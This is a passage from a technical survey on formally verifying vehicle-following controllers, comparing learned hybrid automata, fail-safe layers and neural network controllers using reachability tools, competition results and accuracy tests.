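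The other error occurs when the assumptions are so strict that the safety controller never has to do anything. In an example from Selvaraj and colleagues, the engineer assumes that the nominal controller never moves the car further in one step than the car's braking distance. Obstacles are always at least that far away, so the car cannot hit one whatever the safety controller does. Selvaraj and colleagues call such a safety controller unchallenged. To detect the error, an engineer can delete the safety controller from the model and try the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the original proof established nothing about the safety controller.

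In Lin's table of verdicts, the proof still holds when MOHA is replaced with a follower that can do anything, but it fails when the safety state is removed. SpaceEx therefore verified the safety state, and the proof is not evidence about MOHA. Unlike the faulty controllers, the combination is safe within its limits, but it would be wrong to credit the learned automaton for that. The highway limits are a more practical concern, because even a half-second headway would pass verification if the leader never drops below 22 m/s.

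### Fail-safe layers

Some engineers build this division of labour into their design from the start. In *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control*, Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek describe a two-part controller from the Technical University of Munich. A nominal controller handles ordinary driving, and a verified fail-safe controller takes over when necessary. According to the paper, the nominal controller can be anything, "even neural networks", and a manufacturer can replace it without certifying the car's safety again.

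Every tenth of a second, the nominal controller plans its next move. A program adds a braking manoeuvre to the end of that move and checks whether the car would stop behind the leader if the leader immediately braked at full force. If so, the car carries out the move. Otherwise, it follows the braking manoeuvre from the previous step, which has already passed the check. The driver can switch the system on only when a manoeuvre that passes this check exists, and each step either provides a new one or uses the old one. This proves safety by induction, without assuming anything about how the nominal controller works.

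The check compares only where the two cars would stop, which would not be enough if the follower could brake harder than the leader. Althoff and colleagues give the example of a car at 40 m/s that is 20 m behind another at 20 m/s. If the follower brakes at 10 m/s² and the leader at 3 m/s², the follower's calculated stopping point is behind the leader's, but the cars collide before stopping. The Munich system avoids this by assuming that leaders can brake at 10.5 m/s², slightly harder than the follower's 10 m/s².

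Its assumptions about traffic are much broader than those in the MOHA check. The leader may brake to a standstill, and the program also accounts for cars further ahead, in case the nearest one swerves and reveals a stationary vehicle. It allows for sensor errors and for brakes that do not deliver exactly the commanded force. If another car cuts in too closely, nobody can guarantee safety at that moment. The follower must then restore a safe distance within a set time, provided the other car does not brake harder than 2 m/s². If a collision is unavoidable, the follower brakes fully to reduce the impact.

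The fail-safe braking also starts gently, unlike MOHA's safety state. In *Adaptive Cruise Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Vehicles*, Magdici and Althoff compared several braking profiles for an earlier version. Immediate full braking needs the shortest safe distance but is uncomfortable, while braking that builds slowly throughout needs a long one. They chose one that builds smoothly to full force and then holds it. Most threats disappear before the car brakes hard, and the nominal controller then resumes.

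A hybrid automaton can also serve as the safety layer. Sarwar and colleagues use one as a supervisor that can delay or block a command as well as insert one. In their cruise-control example, it blocks a request to accelerate when the gap is 79 m. An engineer has to read and check only this automaton, which has five modes besides its unsafe state. The example assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed, so it does not show that the rule would handle sudden braking.

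Althoff and colleagues also tested whether passengers would accept a proved controller. In a BMW driving simulator, 31 people tried the proved controller and a standard one in five situations, and rated each from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings.

| Situation | Feeling of safety: proved | Feeling of safety: standard | Comfort: proved | Comfort: standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes fully | 4.16 | 4.13 | 3.87 | 3.58 |
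| Leader swerves and reveals a stationary car | 4.19 | 3.58 | 4.16 | 2.52 |
| Aggressive cut-in | 3.68 | 3.06 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Smooth cut-in | 4.94 | 3.97 | 4.68 | 2.19 |
| End of a traffic jam | 2.32 | 1.97 | 2.10 | 1.87 |

The proved controller's advantage was statistically significant for comfort in the middle three situations and for feeling of safety in all but the first. The standard controller considered only one leading car and had no strategy for cut-ins, which partly explains its low ratings in the middle three situations. About three quarters of the participants wanted to intervene at the end of the traffic jam, whichever controller was driving.

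## Why neural network controllers are harder to check

Without a fail-safe layer like the one in the Munich design, someone has to check the learned controller itself. Lin and colleagues argue that this is easier for an automaton than for a neural network, because the automaton's "logical nature" makes it suitable for formal verification. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A hybrid automaton has a form that a model checker can work with, and a network does not.
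2. Checking a network takes far more computation.
3. Existing methods check a network's output at a single moment and cannot follow the car it drives over time.

### Networks in the form of automata

The first premise is mistaken. Like the networks in neural abstractions, a ReLU controller is affine on each of its regions, so if the equations for the cars are affine too, the whole system is a hybrid automaton of the kind SpaceEx accepts. A network with two hidden units is enough to show this. Its inputs are the gap $g$, the follower's speed $v$ and the leader's speed $u$, and its output is the follower's acceleration $a$:

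$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 10 + 2v - g), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ v - u), \qquad a = 0.5 - 0.1\,h_1 - 0.3\,h_2.$$

The first unit is active when the gap is less than 10 m plus two seconds of travel, and the second when the follower is closing in. Each combination gives a different law:

| | Leader at least as fast ($v \leq u$) | Follower faster ($v > u$) |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap ($g \geq 10 + 2v$) | $a = 0.5$ | $a = 0.5 - 0.3(v-u)$ |
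| Small gap ($g < 10 + 2v$) | $a = 0.1(g - 5 - 2v)$ | $a = 0.3(u-v) + 0.1(g - 5 - 2v)$ |

The law at the bottom right is Helly's, with $C_1 = 0.3$, $C_2 = 0.1$, $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 2$. The table describes an automaton with four modes, affine flows and linear guards. If the network issues a command only every 0.1 seconds, the automaton also needs a clock. Each time the clock reaches 0.1, a switch resets it to zero and sets $a$ to the value for the current region.

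Some networks use the sigmoid instead, a smooth S-shaped function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ that has no flat-sided regions. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, found a way to turn these networks into hybrid automata as well. They use the fact that the slope of the sigmoid depends only on its value:

$$\sigma'(x) = \sigma(x)\,\big(1 - \sigma(x)\big).$$

For a fixed input $x$, let $s(t) = \sigma(tx)$. It starts at $s(0) = 0.5$, follows the differential equation $\dot{s} = x\,s(1-s)$ and reaches $\sigma(x)$ at $t = 1$. For $x = 2$, it rises from 0.5 to 0.88. The time $t$ is artificial and unrelated to how long the car has been driving.

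For a network with $L$ layers of $N$ units, the automaton has $L+1$ modes, one for each layer plus an initial one, and about $2N$ variables, which hold each unit's output and weighted sum. In a hidden layer's mode, every unit's $s$ follows its equation until $t = 1$. A switch then computes the weighted sums for the next layer and resets each $s$ to 0.5 and $t$ to zero. Ivanov and colleagues join this automaton to a model of the vehicle and pass the result to Flow\*. SpaceEx does not support it because the flows multiply variables together.

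A ReLU network becomes an automaton with few variables but possibly very many modes, while a sigmoid network becomes one with many variables but few modes. Both are hybrid automata, so they must differ from MOHA in size and in whether their parts mean anything to a reader.

### Counting the regions

Each unit in the first hidden layer of a ReLU network switches on at a flat boundary in the input space. With three inputs, each boundary is a plane. These planes divide the input space into regions, and the number of regions depends on how the planes intersect.

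The count is easiest to see in two dimensions, where the boundaries are lines. The earlier lines cut the $n$-th line into at most $n$ pieces, and each piece divides one existing region in two. So $n$ lines make at most $1 + (1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 1 + n + \binom{n}{2}$ regions, where $\binom{n}{2}$ is the number of pairs of lines. The same reasoning in three dimensions adds a term for each group of three planes:

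$$1 + n + \binom{n}{2} + \binom{n}{3}.$$

A single hidden layer of 64 units can thus have up to $1 + 64 + 2{,}016 + 41{,}664 = 43{,}745$ regions, while MOHA has ten. Further layers divide these regions again. A network with five layers of 20 units and three inputs can have at most $1{,}351^5$ regions, or about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$.

These are upper limits, and trained networks often have far fewer regions. Many of the planes may lie outside the range of speeds and gaps that occur on the road. If only ten of the 64 planes cross that range, they make at most 176 regions. The figure of ten also understates MOHA's complexity, because its law depends on the state of the timed automaton as well as on the region. With six modes, there are up to 60 combinations of region and law, and a model checker must track 34 states.

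The laws of a network's regions are closely related. The network with 64 hidden units has only 321 parameters, and crossing one plane adds or removes the contribution of one unit. An engineer could print the law for any region and read it like one of MOHA's. The boundaries between regions are harder to interpret. MOHA's lie halfway between typical traffic situations, which a reader can look up in a table of ten centres. A plane in a trained network can be defined by any weighted combination of the inputs, and nothing in the training makes it correspond to something a driver would recognise. The planes in the two-unit example have a clear meaning only because we chose them by hand.

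### The cost of checking one decision

The simplest check on a controller is whether its output can leave a given range when each input stays within fixed bounds. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Althoff and colleagues mention the result in the 2026 report on the ARCH competition's category for neural network controllers.

This is because such networks can represent logical puzzles in which the task is to find true or false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, this condition fails only when $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$. The unit $\max(0,\ x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$ outputs 1 in that case and 0 for the other seven combinations of values. A network can have one such unit for each condition, plus others that rule out inputs between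 0 and 1. Finding an input that makes every unit output 0 then solves the puzzle, and puzzles of this kind are NP-complete.

Researchers use networks built this way to test verification programs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 of them, half with a solution and half without. The organisers know the right answers, so they can catch programs that give wrong ones. Because a false proof of safety is worse than none, the competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

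The same question is easy to answer for MOHA because each law is a single affine function in each region, and standard methods quickly find the largest and smallest values of such a function on a flat-sided set. At most 60 of these calculations cover every combination of region and law. The second premise is therefore correct in the worst case for a single decision.

A trained controller may be far easier to check than the worst case. Networks have no advantage over MOHA in decidability, even though an NP-complete problem is decidable and safety is undecidable for affine hybrid automata in general. The NP-complete problem concerns a network in isolation, whereas a network that drives a car is part of a hybrid automaton too. For sigmoid networks, Ivanov and colleagues proved that the question about a single decision is decidable with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the numbers.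 With more layers, their proof relies on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials.

Checking programs avoid listing all the regions by putting straight-line limits on each ReLU's output. Suppose the weighted sum $z$ entering a ReLU can lie anywhere between −1 and 3. The output is then never above the line $0.75(z+1)$ and never below zero or $z$. The upper line is exact at both ends of the range and 0.75 too high at $z = 0$. The program passes such limits through the layers to get limits on the final output. If those are too loose to prove the property, the program splits the problem into two cases, $z \leq 0$ and $z \geq 0$, and the unit is exactly affine in each.

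A unit whose sum stays positive or stays negative throughout the box needs no such split. The amount of computation therefore depends mainly on how many units can switch within the box. If the box is small, there may be only a few such units, even in a large network. α,β-CROWN, the program that won VNN-COMP 2025, works this way and runs on graphics processors.

The time a check takes is still hard to predict. A standard test case, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid each other. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original checks took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished.

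### How errors grow in a loop

A car's controller makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the inputs to the next, so over-approximation errors can build up even if the controller works well.

Suppose a controller corrects the gap once per second. If $e$ is the difference between the gap and its target, the controller changes $e$ by $c = -0.5e$, which halves it every second. If $e$ starts between 9 and 11 m, it is between 4.5 and 5.5 m after one second. But a program might calculate the range of $c$, −5.5 to −4.5 m, and add it to the range of $e$. The result is 3.5 to 6.5 m, because the program has combined a difference of 9 m with the correction for 11 m, and vice versa. The range has grown from 2 m to 3 m wide when it should have shrunk to 1 m. After ten seconds, the calculated range is 115 m wide, while the true one is 2 mm wide.

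The remedy is to keep track of how the command depends on the current difference $e$. If the program stores the command as $-0.5e$ plus an error between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the next difference is $0.5e$ plus that error. Each step now halves the earlier errors, so their sum never exceeds $\varepsilon(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots) = 2\varepsilon$.

The tools in the ARCH competition do this in different ways. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network from α,β-CROWN with Taylor models of the vehicle. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting values with an error range attached, so it preserves the link between each speed and its gap. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the vehicle, and CORA describes sets by polynomials in shared variables. These methods don't help much if the vehicle itself magnifies small differences, because the errors grow too.

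Splitting the starting set helps when a network reacts very differently in different parts of it. For a quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the set into 1,024 parts and checked them in parallel.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to check. Althoff and colleagues compare two networks with the same number of weights that steer the same simulated robot around the same obstacle. The first learned by ordinary trial and error. The second learned from whole sets of possible situations at once, which discourages it from reacting sharply to small changes. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second. Size alone therefore does not determine how hard a network is to check.

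### From single steps to whole journeys

Lin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers verified network controllers in an essentially "non-dynamical" way, by checking inputs and outputs at each time step. They acknowledged that researchers could combine several steps, but expected this to cause large over-approximation errors and require a lot of computation.

The first part of this claim was already out of date, since Ivanov and colleagues had verified networks in a loop with a vehicle the year before. In one of their tests, a car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the opposite one. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 units. The researchers divided the starting positions into 13 intervals and proved for 12 of them that the car reaches the top within 112 steps and with a reward of at least 90. The proof failed for the last interval, where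 they found a starting point that earned only 88, so the property does not hold there.

Lin and colleagues were right that verification was slow at the time. For a network with 32 hidden units, each of the 12 proofs took 8 to 24 minutes, or about three hours in total. But Ivanov and colleagues found that the time grew only linearly with the number of layers. Another method, which approximated each sigmoid with straight line segments, was faster on small networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth.

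By 2026, checking a network in a loop had become routine for small controllers. Althoff and colleagues report results from four tools on 12 problems, all run on the same machine. The table shows four of the problems, with the navigation task listed once for each of its two networks. Times are in seconds, "no proof" means a tool tried and failed, and a dash means it reported no result.

| Problem | Hidden layers and units | Successive commands | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
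|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 × 20 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 2 × 64 | 30 | 412 | 135 | – | No proof |
| Navigation, set-based training | 2 × 64 | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | – | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | 40 | No proof | – | – | No proof |

The immrax times are not fully comparable, because immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at intervals. This difference can change the verification result. On a pendulum problem, the other three tools proved that the controller succeeds with 20 commands per second, while immrax found that it fails with continuous control.

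The cruise control problem is the closest to MOHA's task. The follower starts at about 30 m/s, between 79 and 100 m behind a leader travelling at about 32 m/s. The leader then receives a command to brake at 2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the network must keep a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance the follower travels in 1.4 seconds, which comes to 52 m at 30 m/s. All four tools proved that the network keeps this gap.

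The benchmark is a much easier problem than the one Lin and colleagues set for MOHA. In their problem, the leader can change its braking at any moment, and the cars' starting speeds vary by 11 m/s. In the benchmark, the leader's command is fixed and each starting speed varies by only 0.2 m/s. A follower that held its speed would pass. In the worst case, it would cover 151 m in five seconds while the leader covered about 139 m, so the gap would shrink from 79 to 67 m, well above the required 52 m. (This arithmetic is not in the competition report.) To fail, the network would have to command a steady acceleration of roughly 0.9 m/s². The proof therefore rules out that serious mistake, but it is no evidence that the network brakes when it needs to.

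A more severe test is VerticalCAS, a system that tells a pilot whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its previous advice determines which of nine small networks gives the next advice, so it is a hybrid automaton with a network in each mode. Assuming the pilot always responds with the middle of the permitted accelerations, the tools proved that an aircraft descending at 19.5 or 22.5 feet per second avoids a near-collision at each of the next ten one-second steps. At 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second, they found runs that end in a near-collision. If the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice, the system is safe only at 19.5 feet per second. CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in support for switching between networks, so their developers wrote special programs for this problem.

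The unsolved problems show what still makes a loop difficult to verify. In the docking problem, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulated runs stay under control, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach found a proof only after halving the range of starting speeds. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach needed a starting range one hundredth as wide in each variable. Balancing a pole on a cart requires a new command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so even a small error at each step can grow over 500 commands. CORA could verify this problem only for a starting set reduced to 40 percent of its width in every dimension.

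Verification tools for these controllers have recently improved in speed. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) reports speedups of up to tenfold over the previous year. Between 2025 and 2026, JuliaReach's time on a double pendulum fell from 40 to 14 minutes. But Althoff and colleagues found hardly any change over that year in which problems the tools could solve.

### Cameras and large networks

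The networks in the 2026 competition have at most a thousand hidden units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Their inputs are quantities such as speed and distance, which appear in the vehicle's equations. A network that drives by camera instead receives thousands or millions of pixel values, which no equation can calculate from the positions of the cars. These values also depend on the light, the weather and the colour of the vehicle in front. To trace such a network's behaviour over time, a program would need a description of all the images the camera could record in every situation the car can reach.

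One way around this is to replace the camera with a second network that generates images. Kaulen and colleagues describe a test in which the generator takes a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image, and the verification program has to show that the estimate stays close to the true distance. The combined network has only five inputs, although the images inside it have up to 64 × 64 pixels.

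A second test uses a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A generator in front of the controller produces these images from four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that describe the surroundings. The program checks that the controller's output always lies within a given margin of a piecewise affine model. If it does, the margin gives the engineer the bound on the worst error needed to replace the network with a hybrid automaton. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so if it never produces a low sun or a trailer the colour of the sky, the controller remains unchecked in those conditions.

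VNN-COMP includes much larger networks, but most of its problems concern single decisions. The largest network has 138 million parameters and recognises objects in photographs. The problems for this network concern small changes to particular photographs, affecting anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. Each answer covers only small changes to one photograph, while a driving system receives a new image many times per second. Nobody can state the property that matters, such as "the network detects every car", as inequalities on pixels, because that would require a mathematical definition of what a car looks like.

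Researchers often have to simplify vision networks before they can check even these local properties. The object detector in VNN-COMP 2025 is a version of YOLOv2, a well-known design, with a much smaller network in place of the main part, and it takes images of only 52 × 52 pixels. The competition also includes two vision transformers, which relate different parts of an image to each other. They have two or three layers and around 70,000 parameters, and classify only 60 to 62 percent of a standard set of small images correctly.

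No tool has verified the docking network, which has only about 68,000 parameters. Networks that interpret camera images for driving typically have millions or more. The organisers' website, *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (VNN-COMP), gives vision-language-action models, which turn images and verbal instructions into movements, as an example of why verification matters for robots. However, none of the competition's 25 benchmarks from 2025 contains such a model.

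A fail-safe layer does not remove this problem, because it still needs a value for the gap. If a radar measures the gap, an engineer can allow for the sensor's known error. If a neural network estimates the gap from camera images, the safety proof depends on that network's worst error, which nobody can yet bound for all the images a car might encounter.

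## What is given up to make checking possible

A model's expressiveness is the range of behaviours it can produce. A large network can turn camera images into almost any pattern of steering and braking, but nobody can check such a network over a whole journey. MOHA is far less expressive, partly because Lin and his co-authors had to fit it into a form that SpaceEx accepts.

An engineer can make a model less expressive in separate ways, for example by simplifying the equations but keeping many variables. The table shows what the MOHA check kept and left out.

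| Aspect of the model | What the check included | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Flows | Affine laws | The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and other nonlinear laws |
| Guards | Linear conditions | The exact stopping distance, which depends on the square of the speed |
| Modes | Six laws at most | Differences between situations or drivers within a mode |
| Variables | Gap, relative speed and own speed | Brake lights, the slope of the road, camera images |
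| Memory | The state of the timed automaton and the time since the last event | Reaction delay and the longer history of the driving |
| Other road users | One leader in the same lane | Cut-ins, lane changes, crossing traffic |

The limits on flows and guards, and most of those on memory, come from SpaceEx. The designers chose the other restrictions. SpaceEx can handle more than 100 variables, so it would have accepted more than three inputs, but Lin concedes that automata learning suits systems with few dimensions.

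### The cost of affine laws and linear guards

Lin's one-step test found little difference in accuracy between Helly's law and the IDM, so choosing the affine law seemed almost free. That test used ordinary traffic, though, and the two laws differ most in emergencies. Zhang, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior*, give the IDM's desired gap in full. With $v$ for the follower's speed and $u$ for the leader's, it is

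$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,(v-u)}{2\sqrt{a_0 b}},$$

where $s_0$ is the gap at standstill, $T$ the desired headway, $a_0$ the maximum acceleration and $b$ a comfortable braking rate. The IDM brakes at $a_0(s^*/\Delta x)^2$, apart from its terms for the open road. If the leader is stationary, the last term of $s^*$ alone contributes

$$a_0\left(\frac{v^2}{2\sqrt{a_0 b}\,\Delta x}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{b}\left(\frac{v^2}{2\Delta x}\right)^2.$$

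The expression in the last brackets is the constant deceleration that would just stop the car in time. If the car needs to brake at $2b$, the IDM brakes at $4b$, which reduces the braking needed afterwards. Helly's law has no such term.

In the collision calculated earlier, the follower starts at 33 m/s, 150 m behind a leader at 22 m/s, and the fitted Helly law makes it accelerate. With the illustrative values $s_0 = 2$ m, $T = 1.5$ s, $a_0 = 1$ m/s², $b = 2$ m/s² and a preferred speed of 33 m/s, the IDM would brake at 1.4 m/s² from the start. An IDM fitted to slow traffic might do worse. Still, the restriction to affine flows ruled out a law designed to prevent this kind of collision. Tools for nonlinear flows existed in 2019, but Lin's check used only SpaceEx.

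Linear guards have a similar cost. In the policy that Roohi and colleagues formalised, a follower has to keep at least the distance

$$v\rho + \tfrac12 A\rho^2 + \frac{(v+A\rho)^2}{2b_f} - \frac{u^2}{2b_l},$$

where $\rho$ is its response time, $A$ its maximum acceleration, $b_f$ the braking it can be relied on to apply and $b_l$ the leader's hardest braking. The formula assumes the worst, so the follower accelerates fully until it responds. With MOHA's limits of 6 m/s² for acceleration and 4 m/s² for braking, and speeds of 33 and 22 m/s, the distance is 76 m without a delay and 119 m with a delay of half a second. A linear guard cannot express the squares of the two speeds, and MOHA's headway trigger ignores the leader's speed altogether.

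### Memory and extra variables

An automaton retains only what its designer stores in a mode or a variable. An engineer could store recent commands to restore the reaction delay that Lin dropped from Helly's law. At ten commands per second, a one-second delay would need ten more variables and a clock that triggers a shift of the stored values at every step, which would add many more switches.

Those switches can make the computed reachable set much larger and the computation slower. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026), which describes a verification tool for scenarios with several vehicles, measures both effects on a simple system whose controller acts 100 times per second. After one second, the reachable set was 1.2 times as large as the starting set when the sampling was part of the flow, and 105 times as large when each sample was a separate switch. The separate switches also made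 the computation take 16 times as long. Verse stores sets as boxes and puts a new box around the set at every switch, so a tool with more detailed shapes would lose less precision.

Lin accepted this kind of cost when he added the helper automaton for the PD controller, although the term that needs it is tiny. The controller's command is

$$a_i = 0.8\,e_i + 0.03\,(e_i - e_{i-1}), \qquad e = \Delta x - 20 - v.$$

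If the PD controller acts ten times per second, the sampling rate of the recordings, a closing speed of 11 m/s changes $e$ by about 1.1 m between steps, and the second term adds only 0.03 m/s² of braking. Without that term, the controller would need no memory and would be Helly's law with $C_1 = 0$, $C_2 = 0.8$, $\alpha = 20$ and $\beta = 1$. Because the term is so small, the comparison between MOHA with one mode and the PD controller is mostly a comparison of two sets of parameters for the same law.

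How much memory a car-following model needs is an empirical question. *When Context Is Not Enough* (2025) trains a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, on drone recordings of German motorways (the highD dataset). The time scale in the fitted model peaks sharply at about 0.76 seconds, which the paper interprets as a short memory under typical conditions. At ten samples per second, eight stored values would cover that period. MOHA's memory instead records which regions the car passed through, possibly over many seconds, but not how the speed changed within the last second.

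More inputs could replace some of this memory. Suppose two leaders are travelling at 25 m/s, and one has just started to brake at 4 m/s². MOHA's three inputs are the same in both cases. After a second of braking, the relative speed has changed by 4 m/s, but the single fitted law has added less than 0.2 m/s² of braking. A controller that received the leader's acceleration or the state of its brake lights could respond immediately.

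### The imitation test

Lin also tested whether the controllers drive like people over whole journeys. For each journey in the NGSIM test set, the program supplied the leader's recorded movements and the follower's starting situation. The controller then drove the follower for the rest of the journey, so its mistakes affected the situations it faced next. The error measures how far the controller's driving departs from the human driver's. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes.

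| Controller | Error over whole journeys (m/s) | Same, with safety state | One-step error (m/s) | Same, with safety state | Jerk over whole journeys (m/s³) | Same, with safety state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOHA, several modes | 0.108 | 0.104 | 0.0316 | 0.0329 | 0.0037 | 0.0373 |
| MOHA, one mode | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.0317 | 0.0329 | 0.0029 | 0.0323 |
| PD controller | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.0543 | 0.0488 | 0.0438 | 0.0380 |
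| Neural network | 0.345 | 0.241 | 0.0408 | 0.0423 | 0.0047 | 0.0359 |
| Human drivers | – | – | – | – | 0.0574 | 0.0574 |

A model with several modes is barely more accurate than a model with one. Its error is 4 percent lower over whole journeys and almost the same for single steps. The timed automaton, the clustering and the choice between modes therefore reduce this error very little, although they make the model much harder to check.

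The network predicts single steps better than the PD controller but drives whole journeys far worse. Its error grows more than eightfold between the two tests, while MOHA's grows about 3.4-fold. Models trained only on recorded driving usually have this weakness. Lin ran the network on default settings from earlier papers, while the PD controller used parameters tuned on NGSIM data. A network retrained on its own mistakes, as in DAgger, would have been a stronger baseline.

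The safety state slightly increases MOHA's one-step error but reduces its error over whole journeys. It also reduces the network's whole-journey error by 30 percent. A likely reason is that the safety state stops a follower that has drifted too close, which brings the journey back towards the human one.

Lin concludes that MOHA is more human-like than the other two controllers. The errors support this, but the jerk does not. Without the safety state, MOHA's jerk is about a fifteenth of the human figure, and the PD controller's is the closest to human. In the one-step test, the safety state raises the jerk of MOHA with several modes from 0.0033 to 0.0199 and the network's from 0.0048 to 0.0469. MOHA gets closer to human jerk only when the safety state interrupts its smooth driving with full braking, which is not how human drivers produce jerk.

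These results cannot show how much the restrictions reduce accuracy, because the only model without them was the network, a weak one. To measure the reduction, Lin would have had to run the same test with a reaction delay, the IDM or more inputs.

### Stronger models from 2025

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2025) combine two recurrent networks in *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity*. One identifies the current regime, such as accelerating behind a leader or cruising, and the other predicts the car's motion. Zhou and colleagues used Montanino and Punzo's corrected version of a 15-minute I-80 recording. They trained and validated the model on 856 pairs of cars in three lanes and tested it on 185 pairs in a fourth.

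Their model reduced the mean squared error in acceleration by up to 58 percent compared with other models, including the IDM and other neural networks. This is equivalent to a 36 percent reduction in root-mean-square error. MOHA's one-step improvement over a single law was 3 to 13 percent. The two results have different baselines, and 58 percent is the best case, but they suggest that MOHA leaves a good deal of predictable behaviour unexplained.

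Zhou and colleagues' model also has modes, so modes have uses besides making checking possible. They may help more here than in MOHA because Zhou and colleagues define most of them by what the driver does. A segment counts as accelerating or decelerating if the speed changes at more than 0.5 m/s², whereas MOHA's modes ignore acceleration. Their boundary between following and free driving is less convincing. They estimate each driver's delay in responding to the leader and label everything above the 85th percentile as free driving, so about 15 percent of cases count as free driving however dense the traffic is.

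Zhang, Wu and Sun give each driving regime its own IDM parameters and let both the regime and the surrounding traffic scenario change at random, to avoid averaging over different responses to the same situation. They fitted the model to 100 pairs of cars from highD. They infer the regime at each moment from the whole recording, including later data that a controller on the road would not have.

The random switching would also be a problem for a safety check, because SpaceEx does not use probabilities. An engineer would have to let the automaton switch regimes at any time or not at all. If one regime was dangerously aggressive, the check would include runs that never leave it, even if real drivers leave it within seconds.

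Other researchers combine a readable law with a network. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025) reviews several such models, including one that uses the IDM to guide the training of a network that predicts acceleration. Readers can understand the IDM part, but a checker would still have to deal with the network. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) moves further from readable equations by distilling a car-following network from a large language model. It uses the I-80 and US-101 recordings as well as highD. Training on highD might help MOHA too, since Zhang, Wu and Sun consider it more reliable than NGSIM and it covers the motorway speeds that MOHA's training data lacked.

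### More modes for a closer fit

An engineer can replace a nonlinear condition or law with several linear pieces. The stopping distance at 4 m/s² is $v^2/8$. Lin's braking-distance trigger replaces this curve with a single straight line from zero to 33 m/s, which is 34 m too high at 16.5 m/s. Three lines that meet at 11 and 22 m/s would be at most 3.8 m too high, and six would be less than 1 m too high. The lines never fall below the curve, so the safety argument remains valid. Each piece adds another switch for SpaceEx to track, but adding three is worthwhile because it removes almost all of the error.

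The number of modes needed to approximate a flow accurately grows quickly with the number of variables. If an engineer divides each variable's range into $k$ equal parts and fits an affine law in every cell, with one mode per cell, the largest error for a smooth flow shrinks roughly as $1/k^2$, while the number of modes grows as $k^n$ for $n$ variables. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 32 times as many modes with three variables and 1,000 times as many with six. The model must still include the remaining error as a range of rates.

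Learning also takes more computation. In Zhang, Wu and Sun's model, the number of combined states is the number of driving regimes multiplied by the number of traffic scenarios, and one step of the fitting takes time proportional to the square of that product. Five regimes and five scenarios make 25 states, which gives 625 pairs of states to consider for every sample. Ten of each would give 10,000 pairs.

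### Sampling the flows

A different compromise is to keep the mode changes explicit but treat the motion within each mode as a black box. *DryVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) does this for cars because the logic that decides when to brake is often a short program, while the vehicle's physics may be modelled by a simulator with hundreds of parameters. DryVR needs a graph of the permitted mode changes and a simulator for each mode, but no equations.

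DryVR uses the simulator to learn how quickly nearby runs separate. It looks for two numbers, $K$ and $\gamma$, such that any two runs $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the same mode satisfy

$$\lVert x_1(t) - x_2(t)\rVert \leq K e^{\gamma t}\,\lVert x_1(0)-x_2(0)\rVert.$$

Dividing by the initial distance and taking logarithms turns the right side into $\ln K + \gamma t$, a straight line in $t$. The program can therefore plot the separation of simulated runs in this form against time and choose a line above all the points. If $K = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, every run that starts within 0.5 m of a simulated one is within 0.82 m of it five seconds later, so a single simulation with a margin around it covers infinitely many starting points.

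The result is a proof only if the line also lies above the runs that nobody simulated. A theorem from statistical learning gives a high probability of this, and Fan and colleagues found that 15 to 20 simulations usually gave a bound that held for nearly all further ones. Rare faults can still go undetected. If 1 percent of starting points behave differently, 20 random simulations have an 82 percent chance of missing them all. The guarantee is therefore weaker than SpaceEx's, but it covers laws that SpaceEx cannot accept, including the IDM or a network.

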